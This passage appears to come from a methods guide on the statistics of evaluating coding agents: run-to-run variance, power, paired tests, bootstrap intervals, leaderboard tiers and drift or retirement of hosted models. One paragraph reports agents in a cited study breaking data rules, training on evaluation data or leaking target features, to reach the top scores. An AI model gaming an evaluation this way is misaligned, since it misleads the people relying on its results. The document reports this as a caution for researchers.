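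The exact figures may not apply to the planning team's agent. All three models are open-weight and well behind the best current ones, and neither harness shortens long histories, though many commercial harnesses do. But the spread comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time, and all agents that have not mastered their benchmark have such tasks.

### Where the spread comes from

Let *p_i* be the agent's chance of solving task *i* in one attempt. The result is 1 with probability *p_i* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). If the attempts are independent, the variances add up. The standard deviation of the pass rate on *N* tasks is therefore

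σ = √(Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)) / *N*

A task that the agent always or never solves contributes nothing, and a task that it solves half the time contributes the most, 0.25.

Suppose an agent always solves 48 of 500 tasks, solves 224 half the time and never solves the other 228. On average it solves 48 + 112 = 160 tasks, or 32%. The variances sum to 224 × 0.25 = 56, so the standard deviation is about 7.5 tasks, or 1.5 points. This is the typical figure Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The agent would also have a pass@5 of 53%, almost the same as DeepSWE-preview's.

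Agents with the same average score can vary by different amounts from run to run. An agent that solves the same 160 of 500 tasks every time scores 32% with no variation. If it had an independent 32% chance of solving each task, its score would also average 32%, but with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

The formula also gives the team a cheap way to estimate σ from two runs. Two attempts at task *i* disagree with probability 2*p_i*(1 − *p_i*), so the number of tasks on which two runs disagree, *D*, is on average twice the sum in the formula:

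σ ≈ √(*D*/2) / *N*

If two runs of the control disagree on 112 of the 500 tasks, the estimated standard deviation is √56/500, or 1.5 points again. This estimate is much more precise than one calculated from two total scores, because it uses all 500 tasks. It assumes that attempts are independent. If the provider is slow one afternoon and many tasks exceed their time limit, whole runs will vary more than the formula implies, and this can only be detected with complete runs on different days.

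With a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each arm, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would therefore differ by at least 3 points, the size of the planning step's lead, about one time in six.

### How many runs detect a given gain

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, and the difference between the means of two arms with *n* runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*).

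To keep false alarms at 5%, it accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. That threshold alone isn't enough. If the true gain sat exactly on it, the measured gain would fall below it half the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing the threshold, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. This chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is the experiment's statistical power. Together the conditions require

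δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives the number of runs in each arm:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The table uses the lowest, median and highest σ that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
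|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per arm | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula's smallest run counts are too low because it treats σ as known. A team that has to estimate σ from the same few runs needs somewhat more, and it can't estimate the spread between runs from one run per arm. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues found a significant departure from normality in only one of their 12 configurations, though ten runs are too few for a strict check.

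To detect a gain of 3 points, the planning team needs at least four runs per arm, and six would be safer. If planning adds only 1 point, four runs per arm will detect the gain about 16% of the time. A measured gain has to exceed 2.1 points to count as detected, so any gain the team detected would be more than twice the true one. Small experiments that detect an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

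### 584 runs at one task

A team that uses an agent on its own work may care about a single task that it can score on a scale. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied this case. Agents had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148 on a test set of one million flights that no agent had seen.

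The main experiment paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The six averages lay within 0.0095 of each other, which is less than the typical standard deviation among runs of the same pairing (0.0107).

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then asked how often a comparison of three runs each, a common design, would pick the wrong winner. When two agents used the same model, the one with the lower average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Using the formula above with the constant 15.7 rounded up to 16, they calculated that distinguishing the agents with the widest gap on a given model would take 39 runs per arm on one model and 113 on another. Because they chose these gaps after seeing the data, the counts are probably too low for a new comparison.

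The design could detect a larger effect. In a further 156 runs, the same agents used a bigger model from the same family and gained 0.0091 on average, more than seven standard errors from zero. Detecting that gain would take about 21 runs per arm. But a team that ran each model once would have seen the smaller model do better 28% of the time.

Repeated runs also exposed rule-breaking. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, either by training on a file meant only for evaluation or by calculating features from the flights they were supposed to predict. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that keeps only its highest-scoring run is likely to keep one that broke the rules. Removing them cut the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gaps between pairings. At a rate of ten violations in 312 runs, three runs would contain none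 about 90% of the time, so a small study would probably miss the problem.

In the same data, choosing the best rule-abiding program out of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, about as much as moving to the bigger model. Three attempts are therefore worthwhile for a team that wants one good program, but the team can't determine from them which agent is better.

The counts of 39 and 113 are consistent with the 9 runs for a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, because averaging over 500 tasks removes much of the noise in one run. The single-task study has no such averaging. It covers one prediction problem on hosted models, and its run counts depend on the data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the bigger model's advantage shrank so much that detecting it would take about 82 runs per arm instead of 21.

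### What the guidelines ask

Baltes and colleagues recommend repeating runs, reporting the distribution of the results and justifying the number of repetitions. They don't set a specific number because it depends on the type of study, how variable the task is and how precise the estimate has to be. The table of run counts supports this, since the number of runs needed ranges from 1 to 51 depending on σ and δ.

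Some benchmarks have a fixed minimum number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite guidance to run MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents, at least three times, and Conn notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. These minimums stop people from submitting one lucky run, but three or five runs may still be too few to detect the difference being studied.

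Reporting the distribution of scores means giving the average with a standard deviation or confidence interval, and ideally every run's score. Otherwise a team can publish only its best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, a larger gain than most new techniques offer. If an LLM grades the results and its verdict changes when it grades the same code again, researchers should also report how its verdicts varied for each item, since an average can hide the disagreement.

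### Pilot runs and stopping rules

To justify a number of runs in advance, a team needs values for σ and δ. A pilot can supply σ. The planning team could run the control twice on all 500 tasks, count the tasks on which the runs disagree and apply the formula. It should do the same for the planning version, because a plan might make the agent more consistent or might commit it to a wrong approach from the start. The team should exclude the pilot runs from the final data if it made them before it began interleaving the arms.

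Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise using the smallest difference that would change a decision as δ, which the planning team has already set at 3 points. δ should not come from the pilot, because a gap measured in two runs is mostly noise, and a team that sizes its experiment to detect a gap that was large by chance will use too few runs.

Baltes and colleagues also allow researchers to add runs until the descriptive statistics settle. This suits a team that has no good estimate of σ, but the team needs to define "settled", because three runs can agree closely by luck. With a σ of 1.5 points, the average of four runs still has a standard error of 0.75 points, and the average of nine has 0.5. A better rule is to continue until the standard error of the difference between the arms falls below a value chosen in advance, or until the team reaches the maximum number of runs its budget allows.

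The stopping rule must depend on the precision of the estimate, not on which condition is ahead. Suppose the team tests for an effect of planning at the 5% level after every pair of runs and stops as soon as the difference is significant. If planning has no effect, ten such checks will produce a false positive about 19% of the time.

### Cheaper sets of tasks

Running a random subset of the tasks barely reduces the number of attempts needed to detect a given gain. In the example of the agent with a 32% pass rate, σ is about 3.3 points for 100 randomly chosen tasks, compared with 1.5 for all 500. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take 44 runs of the subset per arm (4,400 attempts), compared with nine runs of the full set (4,500 attempts).

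The team can reduce the number of attempts by dropping tasks whose result never changes. If it kept only the 224 tasks that the agent solves half the time, nine runs would still be enough to detect the same gain and would take 2,016 attempts per arm. But the team shouldn't choose which tasks to drop from the control's results alone. Planning might help on tasks that the control never solves or hurt on tasks that the control always solves, and dropping those tasks would hide the effect. Two pilot runs are also too few to identify tasks whose result never changes, because a task with a 50% chance of success fails both runs a quarter of the time. About 56 of the 224 useful tasks would look as if the agent could never solve them.

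Conn's method selects tasks from public data instead. The DeepSWE benchmark publishes four attempts at each of its 113 tasks for each of 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort. For each task, Conn repeatedly drew one attempt per combination and correlated those results with the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. As a cautious estimate, Conn used the correlation that 95% of the draws exceeded. The median task reached only 0.32 and just 22 of the 113 reached 0.5, so a single attempt at most tasks is a weak predictor of an agent's overall score.

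Conn scored each attempt by the share of the new tests it passed, and this partial credit helped. Scoring the same attempts as pass or fail cut the number of tasks above 0.5 from 22 to 11. The share of tests passed isn't the share of the work done, because several tests may check the same thing, and an agent that passes nine tests out of ten still hasn't fixed the bug. But it is more informative than a zero when choosing between two drafts of a prompt.

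Older methods shrink benchmarks for other purposes. Conn describes SubLIME, which keeps 1% to 20% of a benchmark's items while preserving the ranking of many models, and tinyBenchmarks, which estimates a full score from a small set of anchor questions. A task that helps rank many models can still be too noisy for comparing two versions of one agent.

A selected set of tasks works well during development, when the team is deciding which draft of the planning prompt to keep. The team still has to run all 500 tasks to support its final claim about them.

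### The objection from cost

Nine runs per arm on 500 tasks requires 9,000 attempts, up from 1,000 in the team's original comparison. If an attempt costs $1 with the control and $1.20 with the planning step, the bill rises from $1,100 to $9,900. A design that can detect a 1-point gain would cost $39,600. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours on A100 graphics processors to run 40,000 attempts locally. At that rate, 9,000 similar attempts would take a team with its own processors roughly 790 hours.

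Bjarnason and colleagues concede that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups, but argue that wrong decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. That argument is persuasive for a company about to ship the planning step to every customer, but less so for a doctoral student with a $2,000 budget, who pays for the runs while others bear the cost of a wrong decision.

The number of runs needed depends largely on the size of the gain to be detected. A 10-point gain will show up in a run or two. Small gains cost more to detect and are often not worth having. The planning team doesn't care about a gain below 3 points, and six runs per arm, at a cost of $6,600, would be enough to detect gains of that size or larger. Many runs can also be cheap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that their less expensive agents cost about 50 cents a run at list prices, so even 113 runs of each of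 two agents would cost around $120.

A group that can't afford enough runs can test one change instead of five, use a smaller open-weight model, or make a weaker claim. If the planning team can afford only one run of each version, it can still publish the scores, as long as it says that two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by as much as these scores do.

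## Testing whether a difference is real

The planning team needs a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the planning step makes no difference. It produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

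### Advice from before language models

Software engineers faced this problem long before coding agents, because many of their tools make random choices. A random tester, for example, feeds a program random inputs until something fails. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2011), Arcuri and Briand examined 16 papers from 2009 that evaluated such tools. Half relied on a single run, and only five used any statistical test. Arcuri and Briand advised researchers to run each tool 1,000 times on each problem or explain why not, compare the results with a rank test, and report every p-value and the effect size. They returned to this advice in a journal article, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms* (2012).

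Rank tests can be preferable to comparing averages because averages can mislead. If a random tester finds its first failure after 24, 2 and 274 inputs in three runs, the mean is 100, which is not close to any of the three results. A rank test, such as the Mann-Whitney U-test, uses only the order of the results. The matching effect size is Â12, the estimated probability that a run of one tool scores higher than a run of the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

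Suppose the planning team runs each version three times. The control solves 248, 255 and 263 tasks, and the planning version solves 258, 261 and 270. Planning wins seven of the nine possible pairings of a planning run with a control run, so Â12 is 7/9, or 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.) The six ranks can be split between the two arms in 20 ways, and eight of them are at least as lopsided as this one, so the p-value is 8/20, or 0.4. Even if planning had won all nine pairings, the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.10. This test therefore needs at least four runs per arm to produce a significant result at the 0.05 level.

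Most of this advice applies to AI tools, but some of it needs adapting. At $1 an attempt, 1,000 runs of 500 tasks would cost $500,000 per arm. Arcuri and Briand were thinking of tools that are cheap to run, and they accepted fewer runs if researchers explain why and report how long the experiment took.

Â12 is also a poor guide to whether a gain is worth having. A 3-point gain gives an Â12 of about 0.92 if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, and so does a 1-point gain if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Arcuri and Briand wanted a unitless measure to compare results across very different programs. Pass rates already share a unit, so the planning team should report the gain in points first.

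Rank tests are more useful for time and cost, where a few very long or expensive attempts can dominate the average. But they can favor a different technique than a comparison of means does. Arcuri and Briand describe a case in which a new testing technique needs 15% fewer inputs than random testing on average, but random testing usually needs fewer in any one run. A rank test would correctly favor random testing for a single run, and a comparison of means would correctly favor the new technique on average. A company paying for tokens cares about the mean cost, even if a few expensive attempts dominate it.

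### One run of each version

In the team's original experiment, both versions attempted the same 500 tasks, so the team can sort the results task by task:

| | Planning solved it | Planning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Control solved it | 215 | 40 |
| Control failed | 55 | 190 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, leaves out the 405 tasks on which the versions agree. Only one version solved each of the other 95 tasks, and if planning makes no difference, each version is equally likely to be the one that did. The p-value is the chance that 95 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 55, which is about 0.15. It doesn't depend on the total number of tasks each version solved. Two agents that solved 160 and 175 tasks would get the same p-value if 40 tasks were solved only by the first and 55 only by the second.

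With 95 disagreements, the gap is significant only if the split is 37 to 58 or more uneven, a lead of at least 21 tasks. The team's lead of 15 is too small to be significant.

Arcuri and Briand recommend Fisher's exact test for yes-or-no results, but that test treats the two arms as unrelated groups. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.38, because it counts the difference between easy and hard tasks as noise. Pairing removes that noise, provided both versions faced the same task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review, Jarmak (2026) describes rejecting a planned comparison of this kind because one arm altered the code repository before the agent saw it, so tasks with the same name were different in the two arms.

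### What the test covers

A test on one run of each version allows for the variation between runs, as long as luck on one task is independent of luck on another. Suppose planning is useless, and the agent has the same chance *p* of solving a given task with or without it. Then the probability that only the control solves the task is *p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that only the version with planning solves it is the same. Tasks that the agent solves only sometimes are therefore equally likely to count in favor of either version, as the test assumes.

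If the chances do differ, say *p* for the control and *q* for planning, the probability that the versions disagree on the task is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first two terms on the right are the run-to-run variances of the two versions on that task. The last term can't be negative, so the number of disagreements, which the test uses to measure noise, is on average at least as large as the run-to-run noise. In the planning experiment, the square root of 95 is 9.7 tasks, or 1.9 points, which is close to the 2.1 points by which the gap between two single runs typically varies.

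The test can still give a misleading result when a single problem affects many tasks at once. Suppose planning has no effect, and the planning version and the control would each have solved 45 of the 90 tasks on which they disagree. A server slowdown then makes the control time out on 25 tasks that both would otherwise have solved. The split becomes 70 to 45 in favor of planning, with a p-value of about 0.025. The test counts the 25 timeouts as independent pieces of evidence, although one slowdown caused them all.

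Choosing a run after seeing the scores also makes false positives more likely. If the team runs a useless planning version five times, keeps the best run and compares it with a single control run, it has about a 9% chance of a significant win. The chance is about 2.5% if the team runs the planning version only once.

Jarmak argues that a significance test comparing one run of each method "correctly described the two observed runs" but could not establish that the methods differed. The evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from identical systems and found significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. With a 5% threshold, they should have found them in about 5%.

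Reimers and Gurevych studied systems that researchers train from scratch. Training is random, so two networks made by the same recipe can differ in quality. The random variation in one training run affects every test item, and this shared shock makes Jarmak's claim correct for such systems. The planning team doesn't train a model. Both versions call the same fixed model, and every task gets its own fresh draw, so the claim is too strong for a comparison like this unless something like a server change links the tasks.

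Jarmak's own example doesn't show a test failing either, because the first result would not have been significant in a paired t-test. One configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on five tasks, and the lead shrank to 0.0035 when Jarmak ran each configuration three times. A single task had contributed a gain of 0.300 to the first result. A paired t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences. With one gain that large and an average of 0.054, *t* is at most 0.9, whatever happened on the other four tasks. With five tasks, *t* must be about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level.

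Repeated runs are still worth doing because they can expose shared shocks and make the estimate more precise. With one run per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is −0.8 to 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. The data are compatible with anything from a slight loss from the planning step to a gain more than twice as large as the team hoped.

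### Nine runs, two intervals

Suppose the team runs each version nine times. The version with planning averages 3 points higher, and the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/9), or 0.71 points. The team multiplies this by 2.12, rather than the usual 1.96, because it estimated the spread from only 18 runs. The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.5, or 1.5 to 4.5 points.

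This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so a repeat of the experiment would use the same tasks and its results would differ only through random variation between runs. The interval supports the claim that planning raises this agent's pass rate on these 500 tasks.

To learn whether planning would help on tasks outside the benchmark, the team has to treat the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger supply and estimate how much the gain would vary from sample to sample. For each task, it subtracts the control's success rate over nine runs from the success rate with planning. A task that the control solves in 3 of 9 runs and planning solves in 6 of 9 has a difference of 0.33. If these 500 differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average is 0.25/√500, or 1.1 points, and the interval widens to 0.8 to 5.2 points. This supports the claim that planning would help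 on average on tasks chosen in the same way as these.

The team doesn't need to add run-to-run noise to the second calculation, because the 0.25 already contains it. With a spread of 1.5 points per run, the noise contributes about 0.16, and real differences in how much planning helps each task contribute about 0.19. The two combine as squares (0.16² + 0.19² ≈ 0.25²). More runs reduce only the noise. With unlimited runs, the first interval would shrink to a single point, but the second would still span about 1.3 to 4.7. Narrowing it further would take more tasks.

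| Claim | What would change in a repeat | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planning helps on these 500 tasks | The runs | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| Planning helps on tasks chosen like these | The runs and the tasks | 0.8 to 5.2 points |

Neither interval reaches zero, so planning probably helps. But the team had decided that a gain below 3 points would not justify the cost, and both intervals extend well below 3, so nine runs are not enough to tell whether planning is worth it. The intervals also don't apply to bugs in general, because the benchmark is a convenience sample.

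### Bootstrap intervals

The formulas above assume that averages follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling the data. To treat the tasks as a sample, the team draws 500 tasks from its 500 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 18 results for each task together. It calculates the gap, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps. The method also works for measures that aren't simple averages over tasks, such as corpus-level BLEU, because the team recalculates the whole measure each time.

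The meaning of an interval depends on what the team resamples. Mahmud and colleagues, who tested agents on rewritten code, resampled the runs within each task and kept the tasks fixed. Their intervals therefore describe run-to-run variation on those tasks, as they state. In the configuration with the largest fall, 6.7 points over 26 tasks, three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Without those three, the average fall would have been about 2.5 points. If they had resampled tasks instead, about 4% of the samples would have contained none of the three. The result is good evidence that these 26 tasks became harder for that agent, but much weaker evidence of how much harder another 26 would become.

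A bootstrap that redraws attempts separately for each task assumes that no shock affects several tasks in the same run. Redrawing whole runs would preserve such shocks, but then the bootstrap has only as many units as there are runs. Jarmak cites a reinforcement learning study by Colas and colleagues in which bootstrap tests on fewer than ten runs raised false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%. With three runs per arm, a bootstrap over runs gives an interval that looks more precise than it is.

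### Tasks from the same project

SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 projects, and planning may affect tasks from the same project in the same way. A plan might help in a project whose bugs usually involve several files but not in one whose bugs are one-line mistakes. In that case, 42 tasks from one project provide less information about new projects than 42 tasks from 42 projects.

Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If each project supplies *m* tasks, and the gains on two tasks from the same project have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

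1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 500 tasks spread evenly over 12 projects, *m* is about 42 tasks per project. A within-project correlation of only 0.02 then multiplies the variance by 1.8 and the standard error by 1.35, which widens the interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points to roughly 0 to 6. Because there are only 12 projects, the multiplier should also rise from 1.96 to 2.2, which lowers the bottom of the interval to −0.3. The standard error grows even more on real benchmarks, where a few large projects usually supply most of the tasks.

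The team can estimate the effect by averaging the gain within each of the 12 projects and comparing the averages. If planning helps in ten projects, the team can reasonably claim that it would help in a new Python project. If the whole gain comes from one project, the team should report it as a gain on that project. None of this affects the first interval, which applies only to these 500 tasks.

### Many comparisons at once

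Suppose the team tests five drafts of the planning prompt against the control and gets p-values of 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05, but some of these may be false alarms because the team ran five tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.01, and only the first draft passes. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two drafts pass (0.008 against 0.01, and 0.012 against 0.0125) and the third fails (0.03 against 0.017).

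Arcuri and Briand advise against the Bonferroni correction. If a researcher runs two comparisons and both have a p-value of 0.04, neither is significant after the correction, so the researcher may be tempted to publish one and hide the other. Arcuri and Briand also point out that an engineer has to choose some tool anyway, so if two cost the same, it makes sense to take the one with better results, whatever the p-value.

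That argument holds for a team choosing which draft to keep working on. It is weaker for a published claim that a draft beats the control, because readers will act on the claim without knowing about the drafts that failed. Arcuri and Briand's remedy is to report every p-value. This protects readers as long as researchers do it, because anyone can then apply a correction.

A useful check on any large set of tests is to compare the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Mahmud and colleagues compared results on 432 combinations of task and agent and found 14 significant differences. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce up to about 22, so they drew no conclusions from single tasks and relied on averages over whole configurations. For these, 6 of 16 intervals excluded zero, compared with about one expected by chance.

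### When the test finds nothing

The planning step may still be useful despite the p-value of 0.15. The interval from −0.8 to 6.8 points includes zero, but it also includes gains that would make the step worthwhile to the team.

To show that two versions are equal for practical purposes, a team has to name a margin and show that the difference lies inside it. The planning team's margin could be 3 points either way. The usual method is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that all of it falls between −3 and 3. Suppose each version had solved exactly 255 tasks, with 47 solved only by the control and 47 only by planning. The 90% interval would be −3.2 to 3.2, so even equal scores in a single run of each version would not show that the two are within 3 points of each other.

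Some researchers respond to a null result by calculating the experiment's power from the difference they observed. Jarmak calls this circular. A small observed difference always yields low power, so the calculation largely restates the p-value.

### What this does to leaderboards

Agents ranked next to each other on a leaderboard may not differ significantly in performance. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the published per-task results of the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference between neighbours. The typical pair of neighbours had different results on 61 tasks, of which one agent solved about 31 and the other about 30, so their total scores differed by one task. The smallest p-value among the 29 neighbouring pairs was 0.545. Agents up to five places apart were no easier to distinguish.

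Agents further apart sometimes differed significantly. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 after Holm's method. Liu and colleagues used these tests to sort the agents into tiers. They started with the top agent and went down the list, adding each agent to the current tier until one was significantly worse than the tier's leader. That agent began the next tier.

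| Tier | Tasks solved, of 500 | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 to 396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362 to 378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352 to 359 | 10 |

With Holm's correction, the three tiers became two, of 19 and 11 agents. The last agent in the first tier solved 382 tasks and the first in the second tier solved 378, which is not a significant difference. They are in different tiers only because the agent with 382 is just close enough to the leader to be grouped with it. Agents in the same tier aren't known to be equal either, since Liu and colleagues set no margin for equality. Still, based on the tiers, someone choosing among the top eight may as well go by price or speed.

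Removing the tasks that every leading agent solves does not help detect differences between neighbouring agents, because McNemar's test already uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other does not. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks that separated at least some of the top twenty. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but there were still no significant gaps between neighbours.

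Adding tasks can help, though the number required depends on how lopsided the disagreements are. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks solved by only one agent, a gap becomes significant when the benchmark grows by a factor of about

*k* = 1.96² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

provided the new tasks split in the same proportions. For the planning experiment, *k* is 3.84 × 95/225, or 1.6, so about 800 tasks of the same kind would have been enough. For neighbours at the top of the leaderboard, the typical factor is 52, or about 26,000 tasks. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did differ significantly. The test works well when the agents really are far apart.

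Liu and colleagues caution that their tests leave out run-to-run variation, since each agent submitted one run. But McNemar's test already accounts for chance variation that is independent from task to task. It doesn't account for a provider's server problems affecting a whole run, or for a team submitting the best of several runs, which the published verdicts would not reveal. Either would make some of the 194 significant differences less trustworthy than their p-values suggest.

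## Results from hosted models that change or disappear

A comparison of two versions of an agent assumes that both ran on the same model. With a hosted model, only the provider can ensure this. Suppose the planning team finishes its runs in March and submits a paper, and in September a reviewer asks it to test a shorter plan as well. If the provider has altered the model since March, the team can't compare the new scores with the old ones, and if it has withdrawn the model, the team can't produce new scores.

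### An early dispute about drift

Researchers call a change in a hosted model's behaviour over time *drift*. The best-known measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first draft, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that counted as directly executable fell from 52% to 10%.

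The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither score measured whether the model could tell primes from composites. The June version's programs failed largely because it put formatting marks around the code, and the researchers had run the text unedited. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added as many composite numbers as primes, and accuracy was then 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

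Narayanan and Kapoor argued mainly that a model can keep an ability and still respond differently to an old prompt. That weakens the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but experimenters have a problem either way, because a harness that runs the returned text can fail when the formatting changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two dated snapshots, and a team that had requested the March snapshot by its full name would still have had it in June.

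### General names that move to a newer model

OpenAI uses the name `chat-latest` for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released or updated the model behind that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. If the planning team had run its control under that name in early June and the planning version in early July, it would have compared two models as well as two agents. OpenAI says it will keep updating the model behind the name and recommends other models for production use.

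A model's name doesn't always show whether the provider can switch it to a different snapshot. In October 2025, Anthropic offered undated names that it switched to a model's newest snapshot, typically within a week of a release. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, Anthropic dropped the dates, and an undated name such as `claude-opus-4-6` now refers to one fixed snapshot. A paper therefore has to state whether the name it gives referred to a fixed snapshot when the study ran.

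### Changes behind a fixed name

A snapshot name fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the servers and software that run them, and some of those changes affect the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs from August and September 2025. After a faulty configuration on 25 August, Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Another bug sometimes made the software that finds the most probable tokens return the wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5.

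The names of these models did not change, so pinning a snapshot would not have protected a study. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. An academic team with one or two runs per arm would have been even less likely to notice.

Improvements to a hosted model can change results as much as faults do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The planning experiment sends only text, but a team testing an agent that reads screenshots would have had to start again. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights.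 An agent with a time limit could solve more tasks after such an update because fewer of its attempts would run out of time.

### Retirement

Providers shut down old models to free computing capacity for new ones. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and OpenAI's equivalent, and lifetimes are counted from the date in each snapshot's name.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown | Lifetime |
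|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as its Codex models, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. But its table dates the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 14 October 2026, only three months before their shutdown.

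Providers have already retired models used in some well-known experiments. Most developers in METR's early-2025 trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had retired both by the end of February 2026. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment used GPT-4.1, which is due to be retired within weeks.

Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirement policy. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make old models available again, but has set no date. A team may get a little more time elsewhere, because Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

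### Changed defaults and missing settings

When a request omits a setting, the provider's default applies. GPT-5 did a medium amount of reasoning by default, while GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, did none. A team that had never set the reasoning effort would have switched reasoning off by moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, without touching its code, and this could have caused much of any drop in its score. GPT-5.6 models reuse their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while earlier models did not.

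Most guidance on reproducibility recommends reporting temperature, but many current models no longer let users change it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept a custom temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests to any GPT-6 model must leave temperature out unless reasoning is switched off, which only GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default value, and the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the setting for every model.

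OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models through one API, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A team using it could therefore report a temperature of 0 in good faith, unaware that the setting had no effect.

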